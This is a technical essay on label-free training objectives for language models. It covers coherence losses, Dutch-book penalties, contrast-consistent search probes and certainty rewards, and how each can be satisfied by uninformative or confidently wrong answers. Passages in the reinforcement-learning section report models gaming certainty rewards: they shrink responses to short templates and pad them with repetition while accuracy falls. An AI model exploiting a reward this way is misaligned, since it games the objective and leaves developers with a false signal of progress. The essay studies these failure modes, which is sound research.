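# Tradeoffs between logical coherence and informativeness in training objectives

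## Why does a maximally uncertain answer pass coherence checks?

A training objective is the quantity that a learning algorithm lowers (a loss) or raises (a reward) as it adjusts a model. Most objectives for language models measure how far the model's answers are from labels, the right answers supplied by a person or a program. A smaller family of objectives needs no labels and instead penalizes the model when its answers to logically related questions contradict one another, for instance when it gives 80% to a statement and 40% to the statement's negation. A model that gives 50% to every claim and 50% to every negation avoids this penalty because each pair adds up to 100%, but its answers are useless to a reader. Designers therefore add a confidence term, a part of the loss or reward that favors answers further from 50%. A model can still satisfy both requirements with answers that are confident,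 consistent and false.

Label-free objectives are attractive because people can't reliably label questions whose answers they can't check. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a model that imitates human text picks up human misconceptions, and that a model rewarded by human raters may pick up errors the raters miss. They attributed these problems to the training objective, so they did not expect larger models to fix them.

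*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) considers models that are better than any available judge. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a World Cup, a judge who can't assess that forecast still knows that Argentina's chance of surviving the group stage must be at least 50% by the same model. A model that gives a lower number has made at least one wrong forecast, though nobody knows which. The paper also applies this method to Leela, a chess engine that beats every human. In some positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed Leela's estimated chance of winning by up to 69%, even though it changes nothing about the game.

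Coherence checks can prove that a model has made an error, but passing them proves little, and Fluri and colleagues warn against trusting a model because it passes. This limit does no harm when developers use the checks only to find faults. It matters once they train on the checks, as Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) urge in *Position*. Training pushes the model toward some set of answers that passes, so developers need to know every set that would pass. Pres and colleagues keep a second, ordinary loss in their proposal "to prevent trivial solutions".

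### Credences, worlds and two basic checks

A credence is the probability a model assigns to a statement being true. Some researchers ask the model for a number, and others use the probability it gives to "yes" as its next word; the mathematics is the same either way. A consistent world assigns true or false to every statement without breaking any logical rule. Two unrelated statements A and B allow four consistent worlds (both true, only A, only B, neither). If A implies B, the world where only A is true is inconsistent, which leaves three.

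Credences are coherent when they could all come from one probability distribution over consistent worlds. The credence in each statement must then equal the total probability of the worlds where that statement is true. A coherence loss is a training penalty that grows as credences deviate further from checks that follow from this definition.

Negation is the simplest check. Exactly one of A and not-A is true in every world, so p(A) + p(not A) must equal 1. Fluri and colleagues measured the absolute gap between this sum and 1 on 175 pairs of forecasting questions. The gap exceeded 0.2 on 52.6% of the pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo and 10.9% for GPT-4. These models are old, but newer ones still fail similar checks, as the 2026 measurements below show.

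For conjunctions, the rule is a pair of bounds:

max(0, p(A) + p(B) − 1) ≤ p(A and B) ≤ min(p(A), p(B))

The upper bound holds because any world where both statements are true is a world where A is true, and likewise for B. The lower bound holds because all the worlds together weigh only 1. If the A-worlds weigh 0.7 and the B-worlds 0.8, they must overlap by at least 0.5. Every value between the bounds is possible for some distribution, so no tighter bounds hold in general.

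The literature mixes up confidence and informativeness. Confidence is how far credences are from maximal uncertainty, whether or not they are right. The usual measure is entropy, which for a single credence p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 1 bit at 0.5, about 0.72 bits at 0.8, and 0 at certainty. Informativeness is how much a reader can learn from the answers about what is true. Hedging means moving credences toward maximal uncertainty, for whatever reason.

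Suppose three respondents answer a hundred yes-or-no questions, and each gives a statement and its negation credences that sum to 1. The first always answers 0.5. The second flips a coin for each question to choose between 0.99 and 0.01. The third answers 0.9 or 0.1 and is on the correct side of 0.5 nine times in ten. All three have a coherence loss of zero, even though the second is the most confident and its answers carry no information. Their Brier scores (the mean squared gap between credence and outcome, where lower is better) are 0.25, about 0.49 and 0.09, but computing these scores requires labels, which the designer doesn't have.

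This confusion of terms occurs in practice. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a single-author preprint without peer review, reports an "informativeness" score that measures confidence, calculated as one minus the ratio of a credence's entropy to its maximum entropy. Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model, scored near the maximum on almost every pattern of question in a test set that mixed real-world facts with invented entities, while its measured incoherence was close to zero. Dragonevskiy interprets this combination as partly "confident degeneration", and the coin-flipper would have produced the same combination.

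### Where 0.5 everywhere passes and where it fails

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) compiles ten checks for testing forecasting models and notes that a forecaster who says 50% to everything would pass several of them. The table below shows the results for all ten. P, Q and R are statements, and "Q given P" is a conditional question. The last column gives equal weight to every consistent world of unrelated statements.

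| Check | Rule | 0.5 everywhere | Equal weight on every world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(P) + p(not P) = 1 | passes | passes |
| Paraphrase | p(P) = p(Q) if they mean the same | passes | passes |
| Consequence | p(P) ≤ p(Q) if P implies Q | passes | passes |
| And-or | p(P) + p(Q) = p(P or Q) + p(P and Q) | passes | passes (0.75 + 0.25) |
| And | the conjunction bounds above | passes | passes (0.25) |
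| Or | max(p(P), p(Q)) ≤ p(P or Q) ≤ min(1, p(P) + p(Q)) | passes | passes (0.75) |
| But | p(P or Q) = p(P) + p(Q and not P) | fails: 0.5 against 1 | passes (0.5 + 0.25) |
| Conditional | p(P) × p(Q given P) = p(P and Q) | fails: 0.25 against 0.5 | passes |
| Double conditional | the same rule with a third statement R | fails: 0.125 against 0.5 | passes |
| Expected evidence | p(P) is the average of p(P given Q) and p(P given not Q), weighted by p(Q) and p(not Q) | passes | passes |

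Answering 0.5 to every question passes seven of the ten checks. It always passes the two basic ones, negation and conjunction, but it fails additivity. The worlds where A is true divide into those where B is also true and those where B is false, so p(A and B) + p(A and not B) must equal p(A). With the constant answer, the sum is 1 and p(A) is 0.5. Each compound's probability is within its conjunction bounds on its own, so the error can be detected only by checking the two together.

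Adding more checks is not enough, because the last column of the table would pass any check derived from the laws of probability. It gives 0.5 to A, 0.5 to B, 0.25 to "A and B" and 0.25 to "A and not B". These values come from an actual probability distribution, but they contain no information about which world is the real one. Paleka and colleagues lean towards adding checks when they say they expect consistency under a wide variety of checks to be difficult without a consistent model of the world. This holds for the constant answer but not for the last column.

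"Maximally uncertain" is therefore ambiguous. Entropy per answer is highest when every answer is 0.5, which gives one bit each, while the 0.25 on a conjunction has only about 0.81 bits. Entropy over whole worlds is highest when every world has equal weight (2 bits for four worlds). No coherence check can remove this second kind of uncertainty. Passing the checks of Paleka and colleagues with equal weights still takes some skill, because the model has to recognize "A and not B" as a compound and notice when one statement implies another. If A implies B, for example, equal weight on the three remaining worlds gives A one third and B two thirds. Adding checks makes such answers harder to compute but not more informative.

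Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked fifteen recent models about the next day's return on a stock. They divided the possible returns into four bins and asked, in separate sessions, for the probability that the return would fall in each bin, each pair of bins, and each triple, 14 events in all. They measured incoherence as the profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the stated probabilities. It ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores covered a much narrower range, from 0.197 to 0.216.

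Andrews and Sarkar did not run the two empty forecasters through this test, but simple arithmetic on their set-up gives the scores. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to all 14 questions gives the four bins a total of 2 instead of 1 and has an incoherence of 0.25, worse than any of the fifteen models. A forecaster who never looks at a price and gives each bin a quarter, each pair a half and each triple three quarters has an incoherence of exactly zero, better than all of them. This forecaster's Brier score is 3/14, or 0.214, whatever the stock does. That is within the range of the real models, near the bad end.

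A Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes at which one objective can improve only if another gets worse. The forecaster that assigns a quarter to each bin is on the frontier when plotted with the fifteen models by incoherence and Brier score, because its incoherence is zero, the lowest possible value. Being on the frontier is evidently not enough to show that a forecaster is good.

People cite the correlation between coherence and accuracy in favour of training for coherence. Andrews and Sarkar found that more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found a positive correlation on their own questions and attributed it partly to better models being better at both. But a model that had learned to give every bin a probability of one quarter would rank first for coherence and near the bottom for accuracy, so a correlation across existing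 models is weak evidence of what would happen if coherence became the training target.

### The shape of the coherent set

Geometry shows why no list of checks could do better. We can represent a set of credences as a point with one coordinate per statement. Each consistent world is a point whose coordinates are 0 or 1. The weighted averages of these worlds form their convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. Credences are coherent exactly when they lie in this hull, a geometric criterion that *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (2018) credits to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti.

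For A and not-A there are two worlds, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the hull is the straight line between them. For A, B and "A and B", the four worlds are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Their hull is a tetrahedron whose four faces are the conjunction bounds. The point (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) passes because it lies on the tetrahedron, halfway along the edge from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). It matches a legitimate state of belief, in which A and B are either both true or both false, with even chances. Someone with that belief would give "A and not B" a credence of zero, so answering 0.5 to that question as well takes the point off the hull. The answer that gives all four worlds equal weight, (0.5, 0.5, 0.25), is the centre of the tetrahedron.

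De Finetti's theorem also has a betting form, which Andrews (2026) recommends in *Revealed Rationality* as a label-free penalty for language models. In this form, each credence is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets at those prices that makes a profit in every world. At prices of 0.8 for A and 0.4 for not-A, a bettor who sells half a ticket of each collects 0.6, pays out 0.5 whatever happens, and keeps 0.1. By the theorem, a Dutch book exists if and only if the credences are incoherent. Andrews's penalty is the largest guaranteed profit for a fixed total stake, so it is zero for coherent credences and positive for all others.

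Because the penalty is zero if and only if the answers lie in the hull, it catches every violation among the questions asked. But it is also zero at the centre of the hull and at every corner, although only one corner matches the real world. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a perfectly coherent forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. Andrews concludes that such penalties can be used for measurement and as one part of training, but not as an objective on their own.

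Without labels, one coherent answer could still be ranked above another if it scored at least as well in every possible world. A theorem in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) rules this out for any two different coherent forecasts under proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, where a forecaster does best on average by stating its real credence. For example, a forecast of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for not-A has a squared error on each claim of 0.01 if A is true and 0.81 if A is false, while a forecast of 0.5 for both has an error of 0.25 either way. Preferring the 0.9 forecast therefore requires information about how likely A is, which a designer has to get from somewhere other than logic.

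### Why hedging is cheap to reach

The hull contains the hedged answers among others, but this does not imply that training would end up at them. Hedging is a practical worry because a model can lower its loss by moving toward the centre from any starting point, without gaining any information. The following is a calculation, not an experimental result.

Let u be the equal-weight assignment and p the model's current credences. Pull every credence toward u by the same factor k, between 0 and 1:

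new credence = u + k × (p − u)

Checks such as negation and additivity are linear equations, and the maximally uncertain answer u satisfies them exactly. Moving an answer toward u until a fraction k of the original distance remains therefore multiplies the violation by k. For example, probabilities of 0.8 for A and 0.4 for not-A exceed a total of 1 by 0.2. Halfway to 0.5, they become 0.65 and 0.45, and the excess is 0.1. Nine tenths of the way there, they are 0.53 and 0.49, and the excess is 0.02. Many coherence losses square the violation, so halving the distance cuts those losses to a quarter.

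Moving credences towards the centre shrinks an inequality violation at least in proportion to k, and sometimes removes it entirely. Suppose a model gives A 0.6, B 0.7 and "A and B" 0.8, which breaks the upper conjunction bound by 0.2. Halfway to the centre, the credences are 0.55, 0.6 and 0.525, and the violation is gone. The guaranteed betting profit also shrinks at least in proportion to k because, as Andrews and Sarkar note, it is a convex function of the credences. They applied this convexity to averaging a model's repeated answers to the same question, where the averaged answer can't be less coherent than the individual answers are on average. Averaging helped only modestly, because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical on all five attempts.

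Shrinking helps only if its target is coherent, so moving every answer toward 0.5 helps only on checks that 0.5 everywhere passes. The loss must also measure coherence in the sense defined above. Some losses instead treat a model's answers as independent coin flips. These penalize 0.5 everywhere, because fair coin flips for A and not-A give contradictory answers half the time.

Some measures of violation favour hedging even more strongly. Paleka and colleagues used a logarithmic measure because they thought a contradiction between near-certainties should count for more than one between vague guesses. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 for a statement and its negation sum to 1.1 and score about 0.01, their threshold for failing. Credences of 0.99 and 0.11 also sum to 1.1 but score about 0.057. This seems sensible for judging forecasters. As a training loss, however, the measure would penalise the same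 error more than five times as heavily near certainty, so a model that still makes mistakes could greatly reduce its penalty just by being vague.

A model can do all of this without knowing anything about A or B. In some models, each credence comes from squashing an internal score into the range from 0 to 1, with a score of zero mapping to 0.5. Shrinking all the scores toward zero then moves every credence to 0.5 at once, and the loss on negation pairs ends at zero. Burns and colleagues gave this solution as the reason their label-free method needed more than a consistency loss.

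A model can also reach zero loss without hedging. From credences of 0.8 and 0.4, it could move to 0.8 and 0.2, or to 1 and 0. Where it ends up depends on where it starts, how its credences are linked internally, and what else is in the objective. The argument from shrinking shows that hedging is an easy way to reach zero loss, but it doesn't show how often training leads to hedging.

In a small experiment, Dragonevskiy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on facts with known answers. He added a penalty for incoherence on negation pairs and between two phrasings of the same question. Answering 0.5 to everything passes both checks. He repeated the run with four random seeds. The penalty improved coherence. On new material, the median guaranteed profit on negation pairs fell from 0.237 in the original model to 0.003.

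One of the four runs then reached 85.5% on unseen facts and 97.5% on questions that required chaining comparisons, about level with models Dragonevskiy had trained without the penalty. Two others fell to chance on the chained questions. He found two kinds of collapse in the failures, one with every credence at 0.5 and one with extreme credences that agreed with each other but no longer matched the truth. Both occurred even though the objective still contained a term for getting known facts right. Four runs of one small model are too few to show how common either collapse is, but they do show that training with the same objective on the same data can produce a model that is uncertain about everything, one that is confidently wrong, or one that is both coherent and accurate.

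## Which loss terms are added to discourage hedging?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, combines a coherence loss with a confidence term. It trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, and leaves the language model unchanged. Later methods use other confidence terms, which differ mainly in how strongly they push an answer of 0.5 toward 0 or 1 and in what else they happen to reward.

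### How contrast-consistent search works

Burns and colleagues turn a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into a contrast pair of statements, x⁺, which answers "Yes", and x⁻, which answers "No". They feed each statement to the language model and record its activations, a list of numbers, at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one).

The "Yes" and "No" activations differ because the statements end in different words and because one statement is true and the other false. Only the second difference is relevant, so Burns and colleagues remove the first by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and doing the same for "No". Without this step, a probe could give 1 to every "Yes" and 0 to every "No", which would be confident and consistent but wouldn't distinguish true statements from false ones.

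The probe multiplies the normalized activations by learned weights θ, adds a learned constant b, and squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function σ:

p(x) = σ(θ · x + b)

The loss for each pair has two terms, which CCS adds together and averages over all pairs:

consistency term = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence term = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

Neither term works alone. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything satisfies the consistency term. The confidence term is zero whenever either credence is 0, so a probe can satisfy it by answering 0 to everything, including both "cats are mammals" and its negation. The sum of the terms is zero only when one credence is 1 and the other is 0.

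In the geometry of the previous section, the consistency term pulls each pair onto the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the confidence term pulls it toward the ends of that line. Burns and colleagues suggest that the confidence term could also count as a consistency rule, the law of excluded middle (every statement is either true or false). This seems wrong for credences, because someone who gives 0.5 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation already gives a probability of 1 to one or the other being true. The confidence term adds a preference for certainty that no law of probability requires.

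The confidence term is also asymmetric, because it rewards credences near 0 but not near 1. Suppose an uninformative probe gives every statement the same credence k. Its loss is (2k − 1)² + k², which is lowest at k = 0.4, where it equals 0.2, compared with 0.25 at k = 0.5. The probe therefore minimizes its loss by treating a statement and its negation as both slightly improbable. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) corrects the asymmetry by taking the minimum over p(x⁺), p(x⁻) and their complements, which makes 0.4 and 0.6 equally good. This removes the bias toward "false", but an uninformative probe can still lower its loss by giving incoherent credences.

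### What CCS achieved

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. For each dataset, they trained the probe on unlabeled pairs from ten random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss. The probe's mean accuracy was 71.2%. Calibrated zero-shot, which prompts the language model directly and shifts the threshold until half its answers fall on each side, reached 67.2%. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. These means exclude one model, T0, because it had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

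The four-point gain varies by model. CCS beat calibrated zero-shot by 12.7 points on T5 but did 2.2 points worse on RoBERTa. Without T5, the average gain is a little under two points. The scoring also favored CCS. The loss doesn't determine which side of 0.5 means "yes", so Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the labels and reported the better one, whose accuracy can't be below 50%.

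When Burns and colleagues put a series of absurdly wrong answers before the question, the zero-shot accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. They also found that a series of correct answers had a similar effect on the models, so it is unclear whether the wrong answers misled UnifiedQA or just confused it.

Burns and colleagues also tried a method with neither a consistency term nor a confidence term, which helps show how much of this performance comes from the loss. They subtracted the two activations of each pair and sorted the questions along the top principal component, the direction in which these differences vary most. This method reached 70.1%, about a point below CCS.

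A short calculation suggests why the two are so close. Take a probe with b = 0 and very small weights, so that all its credences are near 0.5. The consistency term then hardly matters, and the average loss is approximately

0.25 − (1/8) × the average of abs(θ · (x⁺ − x⁻))

where x⁺ and x⁻ now stand for the normalized activations. To get away from 0.5 as fast as possible, the probe needs a direction along which the two members of each pair lie far apart. The top principal component is the direction that maximizes the same separation with squares in place of absolute values.

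In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) tested this idea by rewarding the squared separation of each pair along the probe's direction, before any squashing, and penalizing the squared distance of the pair's midpoint from zero. They fixed the length of θ because the squared separation could otherwise grow without limit. Average accuracy was 75.6%, against 71.1% for CCS in the same tests, although they used labels to set the balance between the reward and the penalty. They concluded that accuracy depends mostly on the contrast pairs and little on the exact loss.

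They also give a clear case of confidence without informativeness. On one set of yes-or-no questions, they trained CCS probes on UnifiedQA's encoder and decoder. The encoder probe was much more confident, but its accuracy was 52.3%, compared with 97.8% for the decoder probe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) nonetheless describes the confidence term as "designed to maximize the information extracted by the probe".

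### Confidence terms for a single credence

Many objectives use one credence p per question and set the credence in the negation to 1 − p. This makes negation pairs coherent by construction and the confidence term easier to study by itself. The formulas and slopes below are standard calculations.

Most of these terms come from taking an ordinary accuracy score and putting the model's own answer where the missing label should go. With the Brier score, one option is to average the squared gap over both outcomes, weighted by the model's own credence. This gives

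p(1 − p) = 0.25 − (p − 0.5)²

so lowering it is the same as rewarding squared distance from 0.5. Another option is to treat the more probable answer as the correct one. This gives min(p, 1 − p)², which is the CCS confidence term for a pair that sums to 1.

The same two options exist for the logarithmic score, which is −log₂ of the probability given to the correct answer. Averaging it over the model's own credence gives an entropy penalty. Treating the more probable answer as correct gives −log₂ max(p, 1 − p), the loss for a hard pseudo-label. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) traces today's certainty rewards to these two ideas, entropy minimization from 2004 and high-confidence pseudo-labels from 2013.

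The entropy penalty averages over both answers, which produces a smooth hill with a flat top at a credence of 0.5. The CCS term picks the more probable answer, which produces a sharp peak there. At exactly 0.5 the entropy penalty has a slope of zero and gives no push. It falls by only 0.06 bits per unit of credence at 0.51, and by 0.58 at 0.6. Near 0.5 the push is proportional to the distance from 0.5. A question that starts at 0.501 drifts up and one that starts at 0.499 drifts down, so accidental differences of this size decide which answer the model ends up confident in. The starting side also decides the direction with the CCS term, but the slope is close to 1 as soon as the credence leaves 0.5.

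The slope of the hedging penalty near 0.5 matters when another part of the objective pulls credences toward 0.5. The gradient of a squared coherence loss shrinks to zero at its minimum, so the loss is too weak to keep a credence very close to 0.5 against a penalty with a slope of 1. It can keep the credence there against an entropy penalty with a small enough weight.

Models usually adjust an internal score, with credence p = σ(score), and the pattern changes a little when the gradient is taken with respect to that score. The gradients of the CCS term and the hard pseudo-label are strongest at p = 0.5 and weaken steadily toward certainty. The entropy penalty's gradient is zero at 0.5, strongest at about 0.82 and 0.18, and weaker again closer to certainty.

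None of these terms is satisfied before the credence reaches 0 or 1. A model that says 0.9 and is right nine times in ten still pays a penalty for not saying 1. A hinge margin avoids this. Its formula is

max(0, m − abs(p − 0.5))

where m is the required distance from 0.5. With m = 0.3, the loss is zero for every credence of at most 0.2 or at least 0.8, and the pushing stops there. The well-calibrated 0.9 is safe, though a well-calibrated 0.6 still gets dragged up to 0.8, and the designer has to choose m without knowing how confident the model ought to be.

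Versions of hard pseudo-labeling behave differently at a credence of 0.5. If the training program recomputes the label at every step, the loss has the sharp peak described above. If it computes the labels once and keeps them, the loss continues to push toward the original answer even if the credence later crosses 0.5. Some versions use only labels above a confidence threshold, such as 0.95. This removes the push from hedged answers, so the loss does not directly correct a model that answers 0.5 to everything. All versions push as strongly toward a wrong pseudo-label as toward a right one.

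### Certainty rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring responses more probable. Certainty rewards compute the score from the model's own next-token probabilities. Let p_t be the distribution over the vocabulary at position t of a response with T tokens y₁ to y_T, and let U be the uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. He and colleagues list these rewards, among others:

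- Token entropy: minus the average over t of the entropy of p_t
- Sequence probability: the product over t of p_t(y_t)
- Self-certainty: the average over t of KL(U ‖ p_t)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For a vocabulary of V tokens, KL(U ‖ p_t) equals −log V minus the average of log p_t(v) over the vocabulary. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses the token-entropy reward. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses self-certainty as its only reward, on the grounds that models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar tasks and that high confidence often goes with being correct.

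When the answer is a single token, either "yes" or "no", the first two rewards reduce to terms already covered. The token entropy reward becomes the entropy penalty. The expected sequence probability becomes p² + (1 − p)², or 0.5 + 2(p − 0.5)², which increases with the squared distance of p from 0.5.

With two options of probability p and 1 − p, self-certainty is −½ log₂(4p(1 − p)). Both its value and its slope are zero at p = 0.5. *No Free Lunch* (2025) derives the general version: with n options, the gradient for each token's score is the token's probability minus 1/n, which is zero when all options are equally probable. Unlike the other terms, self-certainty has no upper limit. Moving from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers entropy by 0.07 bits and raises self-certainty by 1.65 bits, and moving to 0.9999 raises self-certainty by about as much again.

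This changes with a real vocabulary, because self-certainty gives every token equal weight, including tokens that the model would never write. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, "yes" and "no" have just under 0.5 each, and every other token has a probability of one in a billion. Self-certainty is then about 13.3 bits. Moving probability from "no" to "yes" until "no" is also at one in a billion raises self-certainty by only about 0.0003 bits, while token entropy falls from one bit to almost zero. Keeping "yes" and "no" near 0.5 and making every other token ten times less probable raises self-certainty by 3.3 bits. The value of self-certainty therefore depends very little on hedging between two answers, although its gradient does favour whichever answer is ahead.

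It also matters whether training uses a measure such as token entropy as a loss or as a reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes both uses in work by Agarwal and colleagues: one version minimises token entropy directly, and the other rewards responses with low entropy. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that token entropy and self-certainty depend only on the model's next-token distribution at each position, not on which token it then picks. When an answer is a single token, all responses to a prompt therefore get the same reward. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* compares each response's reward with its group's average, so in this case there would be no training signal. In longer responses, the reward favours wording that makes later tokens easy to predict, which is not the same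 as being sure of the answer.

These rewards can therefore favour features of the text that are unrelated to the question. Sequence probability favours short responses. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and a response of 100 tokens scores 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes that penalty but rewards padding. Ten tokens with one bit of entropy each average one bit, and adding 90 tokens of predictable repetition lowers the average to 0.1 bits. In training, He and colleagues found that sequence probability led to short answers and the averaged entropy rewards led to repetitive text.

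Averaging certainty rewards over tokens doesn't reliably keep responses from getting shorter either. Jin and colleagues trained a small model on programming problems with four such averaged rewards, and its responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that training with self-certainty alone reduced responses to templates of about 100 tokens. In runs from *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on a mathematics test fell to zero.

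The fourth reward that Jin and colleagues tested is the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable tokens. For a yes-or-no answer this is abs(2p − 1), which has a slope of magnitude 2 on either side of 0.5, so it pushes p away from 0.5 even when the answer is heavily hedged. He and colleagues class majority-vote rewards separately because they compare whole answers. A majority-vote reward gives 1 to each response whose final answer is the most common in the group, which makes that answer a hard pseudo-label. If the model is split evenly between two answers, chance determines which is more common in the group, and training then reinforces that answer.

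The table gives each term as a loss (lower is better) for a yes-or-no question whose two credences sum to 1. The reinforcement-learning rewards have their signs reversed, and sequence probability is the expected value over the two answers. "Slope" is how fast the loss falls as p moves away from 0.5 in either direction.

| Term | Loss | Value at 0.5 | Slope at 0.5 | Where it is lowest | What else it rewards |
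|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS confidence term | min(p, 1 − p)² | 0.25 | 1 | 0 and 1 | credences near 0, if the pair doesn't sum to 1 |
| Entropy penalty | −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | nothing |
| Squared distance | −(p − 0.5)² | 0 | 0 | 0 and 1 | nothing |
| Hinge margin | max(0, m − abs(p − 0.5)) | m | 1 | anywhere at least m from 0.5 | nothing |
| Hard pseudo-label | −log₂ max(p, 1 − p) | 1 | 2.9 | 0 and 1 | sticking to an earlier answer, if the label is fixed |
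| Token entropy | same as the entropy penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | repetition and predictable wording |
| Sequence probability | −p² − (1 − p)² | −0.5 | 0 | 0 and 1 | brevity |
| Self-certainty | ½ log₂(4p(1 − p)) | 0 | 0 | nowhere: it falls without limit toward 0 and 1 | making irrelevant tokens even less probable |
| Top-two gap | −abs(2p − 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 and 1 | predictable wording |

### None of the terms refers to the truth

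Every formula in the table depends only on the model's probabilities. He and colleagues write most of the certainty rewards in one form, as a comparison between the model's distribution and a reference distribution. The reference is the uniform distribution for self-certainty, the model's own distribution for token entropy, and the token the model wrote for sequence probability. The correct answer is never used as the reference, so any connection to accuracy has to come from the model already being more confident when it is right.

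Swapping "true" and "false" throughout, which replaces p with 1 − p, therefore leaves the loss in every row of the table unchanged. For the rewards on longer text, this holds only if the two answers are equally long and their wording is equally predictable. Otherwise the shorter or more formulaic answer gets a higher reward, whether or not it is correct.

The original CCS term also needs a qualification because it is biased toward 0. If a statement has a credence of 0.2 and its negation has 0.6, the full CCS loss is 0.08. Exchanging the two credences doesn't change the loss, but subtracting each from 1 gives 0.8 and 0.4, which raises it to 0.20. The two operations give the same loss when the credences sum to 1, and under the symmetric term of Farquhar and colleagues they do so for every pair.

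Only the coherence part of the objective can rule out a complete swap of true and false, and Burns and colleagues sketch how. Suppose A is true and B is false, so "A and B" is false. If the model reverses all three answers, it labels A false and "A and B" true, which violates the conjunction bounds. A designer could therefore, in principle, find out which side means "true" without any labels, provided the model handles conjunctions well. Reversals of only some answers are harder to rule out. Farquhar and colleagues proved that, on negation pairs, a probe can reverse any selection of its answers without increasing the symmetric loss.

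## What does the tradeoff curve look like?

How much the two CCS terms conflict depends on how far apart the probe's probabilities for a statement and its negation can be. If the probe can't separate the two statements, it can become more confident only by becoming less coherent. Both terms reach zero when it separates them completely, even if it labels every true statement false and every false one true. In either case, a more serious conflict remains between confidence and accuracy. A model that is more confident than its evidence supports makes larger errors, and coherence checks don't detect them.

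The two small models below make these claims exact. They are calculations made for illustration, not experimental results.

### Coherence against confidence in one contrast pair

Write the probe's two credences as

p(x⁺) = t + d

p(x⁻) = t − d

where t is the midpoint of the two credences and d, the separation, is half the gap between them. Suppose the language model's activations limit d to some value between 0 and 0.5, while the probe can choose t freely. The two CCS terms are then

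coherence loss C = (1 − 2t)²

confidence loss K = (t − d)²

C is zero at t = 0.5, where the credences sum to 1. K is zero at t = d, where the lower credence is 0. Between these two values, moving t lowers one loss and raises the other. Above 0.5 both losses get worse, and below d the lower credence would be negative. Since √C = 1 − 2t and √K = t − d on this range, t cancels when we add the first to twice the second:

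√C + 2√K = 1 − 2d

This is the Pareto frontier for a pair with separation d.

With d = 0, the frontier runs from both credences at 0.5 (C = 0, K = 0.25) to both credences at 0 (C = 1, K = 0). Near the coherent end, a small loss of coherence brings a large gain in confidence. Moving both credences from 0.5 to 0.4 raises C by only 0.04 and lowers K by 0.09. With equal weights, credences of 0.4 give the lowest C + K, which is why the uninformative probe in the previous section settles there.

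Other penalty weights have the same effect to different degrees. If w multiplies the confidence loss, the best midpoint is

t = (2 + wd) / (4 + w)

which is below 0.5 for every positive w unless d is exactly 0.5. Any confidence term of this form, however small its weight, therefore makes the best credences for a partly separated pair slightly incoherent. The symmetric loss of Farquhar and colleagues has the same frontier, except that the probe can also reach it from above 0.5.

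Burns and colleagues calculate the probe's final answer by averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), since both should represent the probability of "Yes". In this notation the average is 0.5 + d. The table gives the best credences at equal weights.

| Separation d | Best p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) | Sum | Total loss | Total loss if the pair sums to 1 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
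| 0.1 | 0.52 and 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.128 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 and 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.0625 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.88 and 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Moving along the frontier changes how incoherent the two raw credences are, but averaging removes this effect, so the midpoint t doesn't appear in the final answer. The conflict between coherence and confidence in CCS is therefore mostly harmless. The answer depends on d, and increasing d lowers the confidence loss without raising the coherence loss.

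At d = 0.5 the frontier shrinks to a single point where both losses are zero. The formulas don't require the statement with credence 1 to be true. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any of a probe's answers can be reversed without increasing the loss, but they add that their proofs show only that probes with reversed answers exist. A linear probe may be unable to express most of them, and training may not find them.

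### What limits the separation in practice

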